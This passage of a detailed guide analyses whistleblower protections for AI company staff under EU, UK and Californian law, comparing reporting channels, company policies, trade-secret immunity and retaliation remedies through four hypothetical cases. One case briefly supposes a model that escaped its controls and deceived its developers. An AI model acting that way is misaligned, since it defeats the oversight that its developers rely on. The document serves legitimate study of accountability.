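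The Directive may not protect every disclosure that the AI Office invites. When the office launched its online reporting tool, it asked for information on activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", even if they might not violate the AI Act. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may have only the office's promise of confidentiality to rely on. In late August 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page described that promise but did not mention protection from retaliation, which had begun three weeks earlier.

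### Differences between member states

Because the Directive sets only a minimum, an employee's rights depend partly on her country. France and Ireland, where several AI companies have offices, protect reports of more than breaches of EU law. French law covers reports of a threat to the general interest, and Irish law covers reports of a danger to any individual's health or safety. A researcher in either country could therefore report a dangerous model without identifying a legal provision that it breaches. German law mainly covers reports of criminal offences, some offences punishable by fines, and breaches in listed areas of law, so a researcher in Berlin would have to tie her report more closely to the AI Act.

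Irish law does not count a matter as wrongdoing if the worker's job is to detect it, unless the employer itself did something wrong or failed to act. A safety tester who finds a dangerous capability may therefore have nothing to report yet, but she does once her managers decide to release the model without fixing it.

Countries also have different rules on anonymous reports and public disclosure. Each may choose whether to accept anonymous reports, and Koivula and Koch found that many had added their own restrictions on public disclosure. In 2024 the European Commission criticised several countries for not covering some breaches and for gaps in their protection against retaliation. When Koivula and Koch wrote, before Article 87 took effect, Ireland had not yet appointed an authority to receive disclosures about AI.

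### Staff employed in the United States

An American working for an AI company in San Francisco can use the AI Office's tool but has no protection from retaliation under the Directive. The Directive protects people only when European law governs their working relationship, regardless of citizenship. According to Koivula and Koch, this covers people based in the EU even under a foreign contract, and people based elsewhere under an EU contract.

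The San Francisco employee cannot easily fill this gap with California law. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local law, so it probably does not protect a report that her company has broken the AI Act. If the same facts also show a breach of SB 53, she can take them to the state attorney general. AIWI notes that American securities law may protect her if the facts show that the company misled investors, though she would have to report to the SEC separately.

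### British law and the missing regulator

The UK left the EU before the Directive's deadline and never implemented it. Its own law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, is older and structured differently. The Act added rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, and Northern Ireland has similar rules. These laws matter for AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there.

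A worker makes a "qualifying disclosure" if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of the following:

- a criminal offence;
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- a danger to the health or safety of any individual;
- damage to the environment;
- sexual harassment, which Parliament added in the Employment Rights Act 2025;
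- deliberate concealment of any of these.

The disclosure can concern something that has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. In principle, a danger to one person is enough. The offence or broken obligation can arise under foreign law, so an engineer in London can report a breach of SB 53. But the courts require facts, not only a general allegation, so a broad warning like Jacob Coxon's would probably fail, as it would under the American bill.

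UK law covers employees, agency workers and many contractors who do the work personally. It excludes most people who are genuinely in business for themselves, volunteers and most job applicants. The Directive covers all of these groups. A confidentiality clause cannot legally prevent a protected disclosure, but a disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

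How much more the worker has to show depends on whom she tells. She can tell her employer or a lawyer without meeting further conditions about her evidence. Ministers list "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, by order, along with the subjects each one handles. To make a protected disclosure to one of them, she must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true and that it falls within that body's subjects. The conditions are much stricter for disclosures to anyone else, including the police, a foreign regulator or a newspaper. She must not act for personal gain, and her choice must be reasonable in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of three conditions: she fears punishment if she uses the normal routes, she has already told her employer or a prescribed person, or no prescribed person exists and she reasonably expects the employer to destroy or hide the evidence.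 She does not have to meet any of these three if the failure is exceptionally serious.

In 2025, the list of prescribed persons had no entry for AI safety and did not include the AI Security Institute. An AI employee can go to the Information Commissioner about personal data or the Competition and Markets Authority about consumer protection. The Health and Safety Executive handles risks to the public from work activities, but it would be hard to argue that this covers a model that helps someone make a weapon. Members of Parliament are on the list only for matters that another listed body covers. The AI Security Institute's staff could best understand a researcher's warning, but to disclose to them she must meet much the same conditions as if she were going to a newspaper. Her choice would, however, be far easier to justify in court.

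Ministers could resolve much of this without a new Act by adding the institute to the list. One objection is that the institute depends on developers' cooperation, and they might cooperate less if their staff could also report to it. A regulator with legal powers would be a better recipient, but Britain has no regulator for frontier AI.

The main reform proposals concern whistleblowing in general. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an independent Office of the Whistleblower in a 2022 bill that did not pass. Such an office could give AI staff somewhere to report concerns, provided it had access to people who can judge a model evaluation. The charity Protect wants to extend the law to more kinds of worker and to require employers to investigate concerns that staff raise, which would help contractors more than the office would.

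### The four test cases in Europe

In the original cases, the insiders report to Californian officials. An insider working in the EU would lose the Directive's protection by reporting to them, because they are not authorities under European law. The table therefore assumes that the insiders in cases A to C report to the AI Office in the EU and to the AI Security Institute in Britain, except for the British engineer in case C, who reports to California's Office of Emergency Services. It also assumes that the company sells the models in cases A, B and D in Europe.

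| Case | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| A: a lawful release that could cost about 40 lives | Probably protected | Probably protected if she warns her managers first |
| B: a contract tester who reports a false safety report | Probably protected | Protected only if he counts as a worker and meets the stricter conditions |
| C: an engineer who reports a missed incident deadline | Doubtful | Probably protected if he reports internally first |
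| D: a researcher who goes to an evaluator | Probably not protected | Possible |
| D: a researcher who goes to a journalist | Protected in an emergency or after an ignored report | Possible, but harder |

The release in case A may break EU law, though the safety employee thought it was legal. The company intends to go ahead without dealing with a danger that Article 55 probably requires it to mitigate. In Britain, a disclosure about a danger to 40 people easily qualifies, so her difficulty is whom to tell. She should put her concern to her managers in writing before going to the institute, because the test results they have seen do not show that she warned them.

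The tester in case B benefits most from European law, which expressly covers contractors. He can report that the company hid evidence of a danger it had to assess and document. In Britain, his status as a worker depends on whether he does the work personally and how independent his business really is. If he qualifies, his report also fits the British category of deliberate concealment.

By contrast, the engineer in case C has a stronger claim under British law than under EU law. The company missed a Californian deadline, which is not a breach of EU law. The AI Act imposes a duty to report serious incidents, but these involve actual harm, and nobody was hurt in his case. He would have to argue that the model's escape from its controls showed poor risk management, and the exemption for research and development might defeat him if the company uses the model only internally. British law covers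 disclosures about breaches of Californian law. If he goes outside the company, it requires him to reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true. He heard about the deception from colleagues, so he should gather enough detail to show that his belief is reasonable.

In case D, the Directive would let the researcher give her results to a journalist if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was imminent or manifest. Oddly, it does not clearly protect her if she gives them to an outside evaluator who would keep them secret, because the evaluator is neither an authority nor the public. She would have a better case if the company had appointed the evaluator to run its internal reporting channel, which the Directive allows.

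British law treats the evaluator more sensibly. If the company has authorised staff to raise concerns with an outsider, the law treats a disclosure made under that procedure as one made to the employer. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to METR's embedded researchers, so an employee in London might qualify, depending on how the company has set out the arrangement. Without such a procedure, she would have to show that approaching the evaluator was reasonable, and a court would probably count the evaluator's expertise and its promise to keep the results confidential in her favour. A journalist offers neither, so to justify going to one she would need to show a graver danger or that the company had ignored an earlier warning.

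## Choosing whom to tell and what to hand over

An insider whom the law protects can usually choose among several recipients for her report. They differ in how fast they reply, how well they understand AI models, how well they keep secrets and what they can make a company do. The order in which she approaches them also matters, because she can add her name to an anonymous report later but can't regain her anonymity once a manager knows she complained.

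### Comparing the channels

The table compares ten channels for a safety employee in California who wants to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53.

| Channel | Legal protection | Speed | Expertise in AI | Confidentiality | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Immediate | Usually high | None | Depends on rank |
| Anonymous company process | Yes | Monthly updates | Depends on who reviews the report | Hides her name, but a small team may give her away | Executives decide |
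| Board | Probably | Quarterly, through the company process | Usually low | Directors may talk to executives | Can overrule the chief executive |
| Attorney general's hotline | Yes | No deadline | Unproven | Guaranteed only during the first review | Can sue under SB 53 |
| EU AI Office's tool | Only if European law governs her job | First reply within seven working days | Specialist | Anonymous if she wishes | Can demand information and impose fines |
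| Federal agency | Yes | Varies | High at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Best developed at the SEC | The SEC can sue, but the Center cannot |
| Legislator | Uncertain | Fast if the office is interested | Usually low | Depends on the office | Can question a company in public |
| Outside evaluator | No | Fast if already inside the company | High | Owed mainly to the company | Can publish, within agreed limits |
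| Support organisation | Only for talking to a lawyer | Varies | Some can find experts | Strongest with a lawyer | None |
| Press | No | Days or weeks | Varies by reporter | Reporters shield sources, but documents can identify them | Publicity |

A manager is the obvious person to tell, but because finding dangers is a safety researcher's job, the company may argue that her warning was ordinary work and not whistleblowing. Ganz and Koch want laws to protect such "duty speech" explicitly. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already does so for reports of lawbreaking, but SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger has no equivalent wording. A researcher should therefore put a serious warning in a separate message that identifies the danger and asks for a decision, instead of leaving it in a routine test report.

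Few offices have both technical expertise and enforcement power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation can interpret a model evaluation but cannot order a company to do anything. The attorney general can sue, but LawAI thinks the office still needs access to specialists who can judge a catastrophic risk. SB 53 protects reports to federal authorities and to the attorney general, so an insider can send the same account to both at the same time.

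The attorney general must refer calls to the state's whistleblower hotline to whichever authority is responsible. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires officials to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, so LawAI's criticism that the hotline has no duty of confidentiality is not quite right. After that review, protection is weaker. SB 53 lets the attorney general pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but this list omits the risk to the employee. A caller who fears exposure should leave her name out, or ask who else will see the report before giving her name.

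The SEC has more experience protecting sources. It accepts anonymous tips, and federal law restricts what it may reveal about the people who send them, but it can act only on securities matters.

Legislators can move quickly, as Senator Hawley did when he sent OpenAI questions about the Hugging Face incident. But few have staff who can judge a test result, and some offices handle secrets more carefully than others. The House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds trains members' staff to work with whistleblowers, so an insider can ask whether an office has had the training. Reporters have more practice at hiding sources, and California's constitution generally stops courts from holding them in contempt for refusing to name one. A company can still check its own logs to see who opened a document that a newspaper quoted.

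### The internal process that SB 53 requires

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires every large frontier developer to give its covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger or that the company has broken the act. The company must then update her every month on its investigation and its response. Because her report is anonymous, the company needs a system that can carry messages both ways.

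At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. LawAI considers this the most important feature because it shows the board what staff are worried about and how well the process works. But if an employee reports a danger the day after a quarterly update, the directors may not hear of it for three months, and by then the company may have released the model.

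When an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the act removes the company's duty to share her report with that person. Read literally, this exception does not forbid the company to share it anyway. The exception also depends on how she words her accusation. If she writes only that a planned release is dangerous, the executive who approved it will receive her report along with everyone else. To trigger the exception, she has to name the executive and explain what he or she did wrong. Even then, the executive's colleagues and subordinates may see the report.

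LawAI finds several other weaknesses. The act does not define "reasonable", so a company could put its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, in charge of the process. Nor does it bar the company from trying to find out who made a report. Identifying the person is easier if only covered employees can use the system, because there are fewer people to suspect. An employee needs only good faith to submit a report but reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore use the process correctly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

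LawAI thinks staff who are not covered employees are probably protected when they use the process to report lawbreaking, because section 1102.5 covers reports to colleagues who can investigate. But SB 53 does not require the company to let these staff use the process.

### What the companies' own policies add

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates reports of misconduct from AI safety concerns. For misconduct, OpenAI promises to aim to acknowledge the report within two business days, check for conflicts of interest, assign an investigator if the allegation is credible and normally send an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the Compliance team and relevant experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right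 people have already dealt with it. OpenAI does not regard this as a formal investigation, and it promises the person who raised the concern only a message when the review ends. SB 53 entitles covered employees to more, requiring monthly updates.

How an employee labels her report could therefore decide what happens to it. OpenAI gives noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as an example of a safety concern. But it counts violations of AI safety law as misconduct, and SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. So an employee who believes that OpenAI skipped a required test can describe this as a suspected violation of the law and ask for an investigation.

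OpenAI also tells staff that they can report to outside authorities without notifying the company, and it mentions the California attorney general's hotline for breaches of SB 53. If staff were right in 2024 that the company's agreements required its consent for such reports, this reverses that rule. The promise does not cover the press, and OpenAI lists media leaks among the examples of misconduct it wants colleagues to report, along with taking documents out of its systems unless the law protects doing so.

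To be protected under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a person must report to an authority before going public, except in emergencies or where the authorities are unreliable. In the EU appendix to its policy, OpenAI suggests that the law may protect someone who goes public after an internal "and/or" external report has brought no adequate response. Koivula and Koch describe the rule in much the same way. An employee in Dublin who relied on OpenAI's wording could lose her protection by going to a newspaper before reporting to an authority.

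Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for breaches of the company's safety framework. The list includes no obvious anonymous channel for dangers that the framework does not mention, although SB 53 requires one for catastrophic dangers. AIWI could not tell from Anthropic's December 2025 policy how it fitted with the company's unpublished policies, or how far it covered research partners and contract staff. AIWI was also unsure why Anthropic considered internal reports of a breach legally protected. If Anthropic is a large frontier developer, there is now a good reason for that view in California, where breaking the framework has been unlawful since January 2026.

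Google DeepMind is hard to compare with the other two because outsiders know its policy mainly through Google's answers to the Future of Life Institute. US law does give its staff one channel. The audit committee of every listed company's board must accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting and auditing, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, has long been listed. These complaints go to directors rather than managers, but few safety concerns are about accounting.

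AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI's leaders detailed criticism of the previous version, so it was partly judging how well the company had taken its advice. The Future of Life Institute also credited OpenAI with having a public policy, but AIWI had contributed research to the institute's 2025 index, so the two reviews are not independent. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* is more sceptical, raising the question of how much of the policy was public relations, given that it followed the row over exit agreements.

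All these reviewers relied on what companies had written or told them, and none could watch a company handle a report. AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their employers' policies. If that is right, a well-drafted policy may make little difference until staff have seen it work.

### The EU AI Office's tool, step by step

The AI Office launched its online tool in November 2025. A report goes through it as follows:

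1. The insider checks that she may use it. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models, or AI systems that the office supervises. eucrim lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can work outside the EU.
2. She writes her report in any official EU language, attaches supporting documents and decides whether to give her name. The office has promised certified encryption and restricted access.
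3. She gets a secure inbox, where she can follow the report's progress and answer questions while staying anonymous.
4. Within seven working days, the office confirms that it has the report. Within 14, it tells her whether the case falls within its powers. If not, AIWI expects it to refer her to a national authority.
5. She receives feedback on what the office has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

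According to AIWI, three staff members receive all reports made through the AI Office's tool and need the whistleblower's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. The important difference between this tool and OpenAI's anonymous line is that a regulator opens the reports instead of the company's own Compliance team. The software probably doesn't set them apart and, judging by their web addresses, may even come from the same supplier.

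Encryption protects a report from interception, but the company may still recognise clues in it, such as a result that only four people had seen, when the office starts asking questions. The Directive, whose confidentiality standards the office has adopted, also lets authorities reveal a whistleblower's identity without consent when EU or national law requires it for an investigation or court case.

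The office cannot stop a San Francisco company from dismissing someone whose job is not governed by European law. It also cannot point to a record of acting on such reports. AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies, found the framework promising but could not verify the protections in practice.

An insider could also give up her anonymity by using the wrong form. The Commission runs a separate complaints tool, open to anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act. Complainants must identify themselves and give contact details, as the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* explains.

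Koivula and Koch, writing before the Directive covered the AI Act, expected national authorities to offer stronger protection than the AI Office. The Directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same terms as reports to national ones, so their advice matters less now for someone with a European contract.

### Getting help before reporting

An insider may not know whether what she has seen is dangerous, unlawful or neither. Several organisations offer help at this stage, and each describes a different service.

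AIWI's Third Opinion is for insiders who are unsure whether they should worry. The insider submits questions anonymously, without confidential information, and AIWI works with her to choose independent experts who answer them. This suits questions such as whether a particular kind of test is normally enough to rule out help with a chemical weapon, but works much less well for questions about an unusual result, because the result itself may be confidential. AIWI also offers grants towards insiders' defence and runs a Contact Hub that connects them with lawyers, who often work for free.

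Psst, a nonprofit, has an online "Safe" in which people can deposit encrypted information. Koivula and Koch write that depositors can ask for free legal advice or choose to be contacted only if someone else raises a similar concern. The second option could be particularly valuable to regulators, since two people who learned of a problem separately are much more convincing than one. But a warning about next month's release could come too late if it stays in the Safe until a second employee comes forward.

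Most of the other groups offer legal help in one country or region. In the United States, Whistleblower Aid provides lawyers, and it represented Frances Haugen when she disclosed internal Facebook documents. Britain's Protect runs a free advice line. In Europe, Koivula and Koch list Germany's Whistleblower-Netzwerk, France's Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte and Transparency International Ireland, which has a free legal advice centre. Belgium gives the job to a public body, the Federal Institute for Human Rights, which offers legal, psychological and technical support and help with legal costs.

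Talking to a lawyer is the safest first step. The lawyer must keep the conversation confidential. The client can usually share confidential company information to get advice, though Outten & Golden, an employment law firm, notes exceptions such as classified information and the company's own communications with its lawyers. Telling a secret to a support group's staff is not itself a protected disclosure, even if they are discreet, so insiders should ask whether they are speaking to a lawyer before they give details.

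Outten & Golden also warns people not to "test the waters" by describing their situation to an AI chatbot. Courts have already required AI companies to keep and disclose records of what users typed. The danger is more immediate for someone whose employer runs the chatbot.

### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

A company that cannot lawfully punish an employee for reporting may still threaten to sue her for taking trade secrets. Congress limited that threat in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, at section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. A disclosure brings no civil or criminal liability under federal or state trade secret law if it meets all these conditions:

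- she makes it to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer;
- she makes it in confidence;
- her only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity applies to any individual, including the contract tester in case B. It also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. If an employee sues for retaliation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in court, as long as she files it under seal and does not otherwise disclose it without a court order.

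Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, or refer to a policy that does. An employer that fails to notify an employee can still sue them, but it cannot recover its legal fees or extra damages for wilful theft. The requirement applies to agreements signed since May 2016 and covers contractors and consultants as well as employees.

The word "solely" seriously limits the immunity. An employee who sends a document to the attorney general and a copy to a friend at a rival company would struggle to claim a single purpose. She may also have to prove her purpose. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurer sued an employee who took documents from its office and gave them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but the federal judge refused to dismiss the case at the start because nobody had yet established what he meant to do with the documents. The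 judge also ordered him to surrender them.

The immunity does not cover breach of contract or unauthorised access to a computer. An engineer who uses a colleague's password to copy test results may commit an offence even if she then gives them to the right official.

For AI, the most important gap in the immunity is that it covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. The employee in case A believes that the release is lawful, so she may have no immunity for trade secrets in her report. SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but a state statute cannot stop a company from bringing a federal trade secret claim. In both situations, the solution is to describe the danger without revealing the secret. For example, an official can act on the warning "The model helped our testers past the step where most attempts fail," which does not disclose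 how the company trained the model or ran the test.

### What to leave out

Officials rarely need the most sensitive material at first. They need to know that it exists, what it shows and where to find it, because an authority with the power to demand documents can then get them from the company. An insider can usually leave out:

- model weights;
- the prompts and answers from a test on weapons, and working instructions for exploiting a security flaw;
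- source code and training methods, unless they are the subject of the report;
- customers' data and colleagues' personal details;
- classified material and the company's legal advice, which need a specialist lawyer before anyone moves them.

The title, date, author and location of a document are often enough for a first report. Giving only these details also protects the insider, since a company can trace a copied file more easily than a description of one. But this works only if the company keeps the document. If she fears that someone will delete it, she should tell the lawyer or the authority immediately, so that they can demand that the company preserve it.

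Koivula and Koch advise insiders to keep a dated timeline and to use their own phones and email accounts. They say photographing a work screen with a personal device is generally safer than taking a screenshot, which the employer might detect, but a photograph that goes undetected can still be unlawful. The Directive protects people who obtain information in breach of contract, but not those who commit a separate crime to get it. In the United States, a court may consider whether the insider took more than she needed. It is best to get legal advice before copying anything.

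### Does reporting spread the secrets?

Companies object that every report gives more people access to a secret, and the objection has some merit. If each office holding a sensitive file has a 2% chance of losing control of it in a given year, the chance that at least one of five offices does so is almost 10%. SB 53 allows the attorney general to send an employee's report to several other bodies, and foreign intelligence services have a strong interest in government offices that hold AI secrets.

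The best reply to this objection is that the law can restrict who receives a report and what they do with it. The AI Office has limited first access to three people. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, and it requires the Office of Emergency Services to let only staff with a specific need to know see summaries of internal model use. Companies may also guard their secrets less closely than the objection implies, judging by William Saunders's testimony about OpenAI's access controls. Telling three trained officials about a weakness in such controls adds little to the risk it already poses, and may get it fixed.

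If only a small group of officials sees a report, they can ignore it without anyone else finding out. European law deals with this by allowing public disclosure when the authorities fail to act. Californian law has no such fallback, so an insider whose report leads to no action can only try another authority. A sensible compromise would keep the technical evidence inside a secure office but require the office to tell the insider by a fixed date what it has decided, as the AI Office has promised to do.

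### A worked choice for case D

The researcher in case D has alarming test results that her company has withheld, and she is deciding whether to give them to an outside evaluator or a journalist. Suppose the release is three weeks away.

She gains little from the company's anonymous process. Management already has the results, so few people ran the tests that she might be identified, and the directors might not see her report until after the release. The process could be worth using if she believed that the directors didn't know about the results and that a colleague on the board's safety committee staff would act quickly, but she has no evidence of that.

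She should first call a lawyer, who can work out whether SB 53 already obliged the company to publish the results or send them to the state. If it did, or if the company has told the public something false about the danger, the company has probably broken the law, and she could then claim the trade secret immunity as well as protection from retaliation. If the only duty is to publish at release, the company hasn't broken it yet, and she should base her disclosure on the danger itself and leave out trade secrets.

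She should then send the same short written account to the attorney general and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is almost certainly a "federal authority" under SB 53. The account should begin with the release date, identify the model and the tests, state the result in general terms, list the relevant documents, and name who decided to withhold them. She should leave out the prompts and answers, and offer to supply more by whatever secure means the officials arrange.

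She may be able to use the evaluator's expertise without leaking. If the company has invited evaluators in and told staff to speak to them openly, she can discuss the results within the terms of that invitation, which she should read first. OpenAI's dismissal of a former contact for outside evaluators is a good reason to get those terms in writing. If there is no such invitation, she can suggest that the attorney general consult the evaluator. If she passed the results to the evaluator herself, she might argue that this was an "indirect" disclosure to government, which the immunity allows, but that reading is untested and the evaluator might not forward the results.

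Going to a journalist should come last. If neither authority replies before the release, she still has protected options, such as reporting to another federal agency or testifying about a suspected breach of law before a public body holding an inquiry. Her confidentiality agreement does not forbid criticism, so she could also tell a reporter, using only public information, that the company's published safety report lacks a kind of test that other developers describe. The company might dismiss her for that conversation, and she would have no whistleblower claim based on it. If she decided that the danger justified giving up her legal protection, she should still withhold the prompts and answers, because readers can understand that the company hid a dangerous result without learning how to reproduce it.

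## Proving retaliation and obtaining a remedy

Whistleblower laws rarely prevent a dismissal, but they give the whistleblower a claim afterwards. She has to prove it against a company that holds most of the documents and will almost certainly give another reason for dismissing her. Legislators have responded by splitting the burden of proof. The employee has to show that her disclosure played some part in how the company treated her, and the company then has to show that it would have treated her the same way without the disclosure.

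### What the employee has to show

Under most American statutes, she has to prove four points to the ordinary civil standard, which means that each is more likely than not:

1. She made a protected disclosure.
2. The people who acted against her knew about it or suspected it.
3. They harmed her, for example by dismissing her or cutting her pay.
4. The disclosure contributed to their decision.

The second point is a problem for anyone who reports anonymously. Suppose the engineer in case C tells the Office of Emergency Services about the missed deadline without giving his name, and a month later the company lays him off with others. If nobody at the company suspected him, he was not chosen because of the report and has no claim. Otherwise, he has to prove that the company knew or suspected he had made the report, perhaps with a message in which his manager guesses who contacted the state.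 He can usually get such a message only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code helps him a little, because it also covers employees whose employer believes they have made a report or are about to make one. The section that SB 53 added has no such wording.

Evidence for the fourth point usually comes from timing, the company's treatment of other staff, and any departure from its normal procedure. For some claims, section 98.6 of California's Labor Code requires courts to presume retaliation if the employer acts against the worker within 90 days of the protected conduct, unless the employer offers evidence of another reason. The section refers to the chapter that contains section 1102.5, but SB 53's protections are in a new chapter, so the presumption may not help someone who reports a catastrophic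 danger that breaks no law. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar 90-day presumption to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

### What the company has to show

Under SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, the employee must show that her disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the company's action. The company must then prove "by clear and convincing evidence" that the action "would have occurred for legitimate, independent reasons" even without the disclosure. The section mistakenly describes the contributing factor as an activity it "proscribed", although it proscribes retaliation and protects disclosure. Older Californian law contains the same mistake, and courts have had no trouble interpreting it.

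A contributing factor does not have to be the main reason. If a manager dismisses a researcher for missed deadlines, rude emails and a report to the attorney general, the report contributed even if the deadlines mattered more. The company can still win by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway for the deadlines and emails. SB 53 requires "clear and convincing" evidence of this, which Californian judges explain to juries as "highly probable". If a court thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have done so, the company loses under SB 53, although it would win under the ordinary civil standard.

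The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report investor fraud, divides the burden in the same way. The Supreme Court explained what the employee must prove in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank's customers and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that managers on the trading desk were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him in 2012 and said it was cutting jobs. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the jury had not been told to look for "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, holding that an employer that dismisses someone because of a protected report breaks the law even if it bears the employee no ill will.

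The ruling matters for AI because a company may sincerely believe it is protecting its secrets. A manager who moves a safety researcher off an unreleased model after she contacts the SEC may feel no hostility towards her, only worry about what she will disclose next. Under *Murray*, his good intentions are no defence if her report contributed to the move.

In February 2025 the appeals court voted two to one to order a new trial in Murray's own case. The trial judge had told jurors that a report counted as a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him, and the majority thought this was too loose. Murray still had no final judgment thirteen years after his dismissal.

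The federal AI bill would also use the contributing-factor test. The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires less of the employee, who has to show only that she made a report or public disclosure and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the company has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". However, the Directive does not specify how strong the company's proof must be, so a national court may accept the company's explanation if it is more likely than not to be true. An American employer may therefore have to meet a higher standard of proof than a European one.

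British law gives the least protection of these against dismissal, because the disclosure must be the only or main reason for it. So the researcher with the missed deadlines and rude emails would probably lose.

| | SB 53 | Sarbanes-Oxley | Federal AI bill | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee proves | Disclosure contributed | Disclosure contributed | Disclosure contributed | Disclosure and harm only |
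| Job and pay | Left to other Californian law | Reinstatement and back pay | Reinstatement and double back pay | Full compensation under national law |
| Temporary order | Yes, from a court | Provisional reinstatement by the Labor Department | None | Required |
| Winner's legal fees | Court may award them | Yes | Yes | National rules |
| Forced arbitration | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Cannot remove rights |
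| Fine for retaliation | None of its own | None | None | Set by each country |

### Getting the job or the money back

Reinstatement is valuable to a safety researcher because she may be unable to do the same work without access to unreleased models. But it sends her back to managers who no longer trust her, and many employees who win their cases prefer money.

Back pay may be worth less than it sounds, because courts generally subtract what the employee earned elsewhere and AI researchers find new jobs quickly. A researcher who earns $480,000 a year and is out of work for four months loses $160,000 in salary. The federal bill would double her back pay to $320,000. If she also lost $1 million in unvested shares, the salary would be the smaller part of her loss. Gitau and colleagues note that courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested equity.

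SB 53's strongest remedy is the temporary injunction. A covered employee can ask a court to intervene while the case continues, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The court must consider the chilling effect on other staff as well as the harm to the employee. The order stays in force even if the company appeals, but it cannot prevent the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct. For a visa holder with 60 days to find a new sponsor, an order within a few weeks could help more than a large award three years later.

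The federal bill has no equivalent, and Gitau and colleagues want to add one. Britain has a version called interim relief, but a dismissed whistleblower has only seven days to apply. If her claim looks likely to succeed, the tribunal can order the employer to take her back or keep paying her until the hearing.

An arbitration clause in an employment contract sends disputes to a private decision-maker, usually in confidence, so the public, colleagues and regulators may never learn what the company did. SB 53 does not ban such clauses. California would struggle to do so, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that federal arbitration law overrode the state's attempt to stop employers from requiring them. A Californian bound by one can still ask a court for a temporary order if the final award might otherwise come too late to help her. The federal bill would void these clauses for whistleblower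 claims, so staff in California have good reason to want it even though their state law is stronger in other respects.

SB 53 also allows a court to make a company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins, but has no matching provision for a company that wins. Lawyers are more likely to take a case without upfront payment if the company may have to pay them.

### Whether the penalties deter

California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, and since 2024 the money has gone to the employee. SB 53 did not raise the amount. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which a company becomes a large frontier developer, the maximum fine is 0.002% of that revenue. The maximum penalty for breaking its own safety framework or failing to report an incident is a hundred times higher, at $1 million per violation. LawAI calls the retaliation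 penalty "meagre" but notes that a lawsuit by the whistleblower could deter companies more.

Suppose a company would gain $5 million by silencing an employee to avoid delaying a release, and that one in four employees treated this way sues and wins. If the only penalty is a $10,000 fine, retaliation costs the company $2,500 on average. If the employee also wins $1 million in damages, the average cost is about $250,000. To cancel out the gain, the company would have to pay a total of $20 million in each successful case.

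Gitau and colleagues propose a federal fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the fine would be at most $5 million, which would bring the average cost in this example to about $1.5 million. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the cap would be $500 million for one dismissal. A company facing such a fine might hesitate to dismiss an employee who had in fact stolen from it but had also raised a safety concern, and a court might find the amount disproportionate.

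Gitau and colleagues note that federal law already makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. This law does not protect the employee in case A, who knows of no offence.

A dismissal that looks like retaliation can hurt an AI company's recruitment as well as cost it money. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. The harm to recruitment depends on whether outsiders believe the employee's account, which they often cannot check.

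### How often claims succeed

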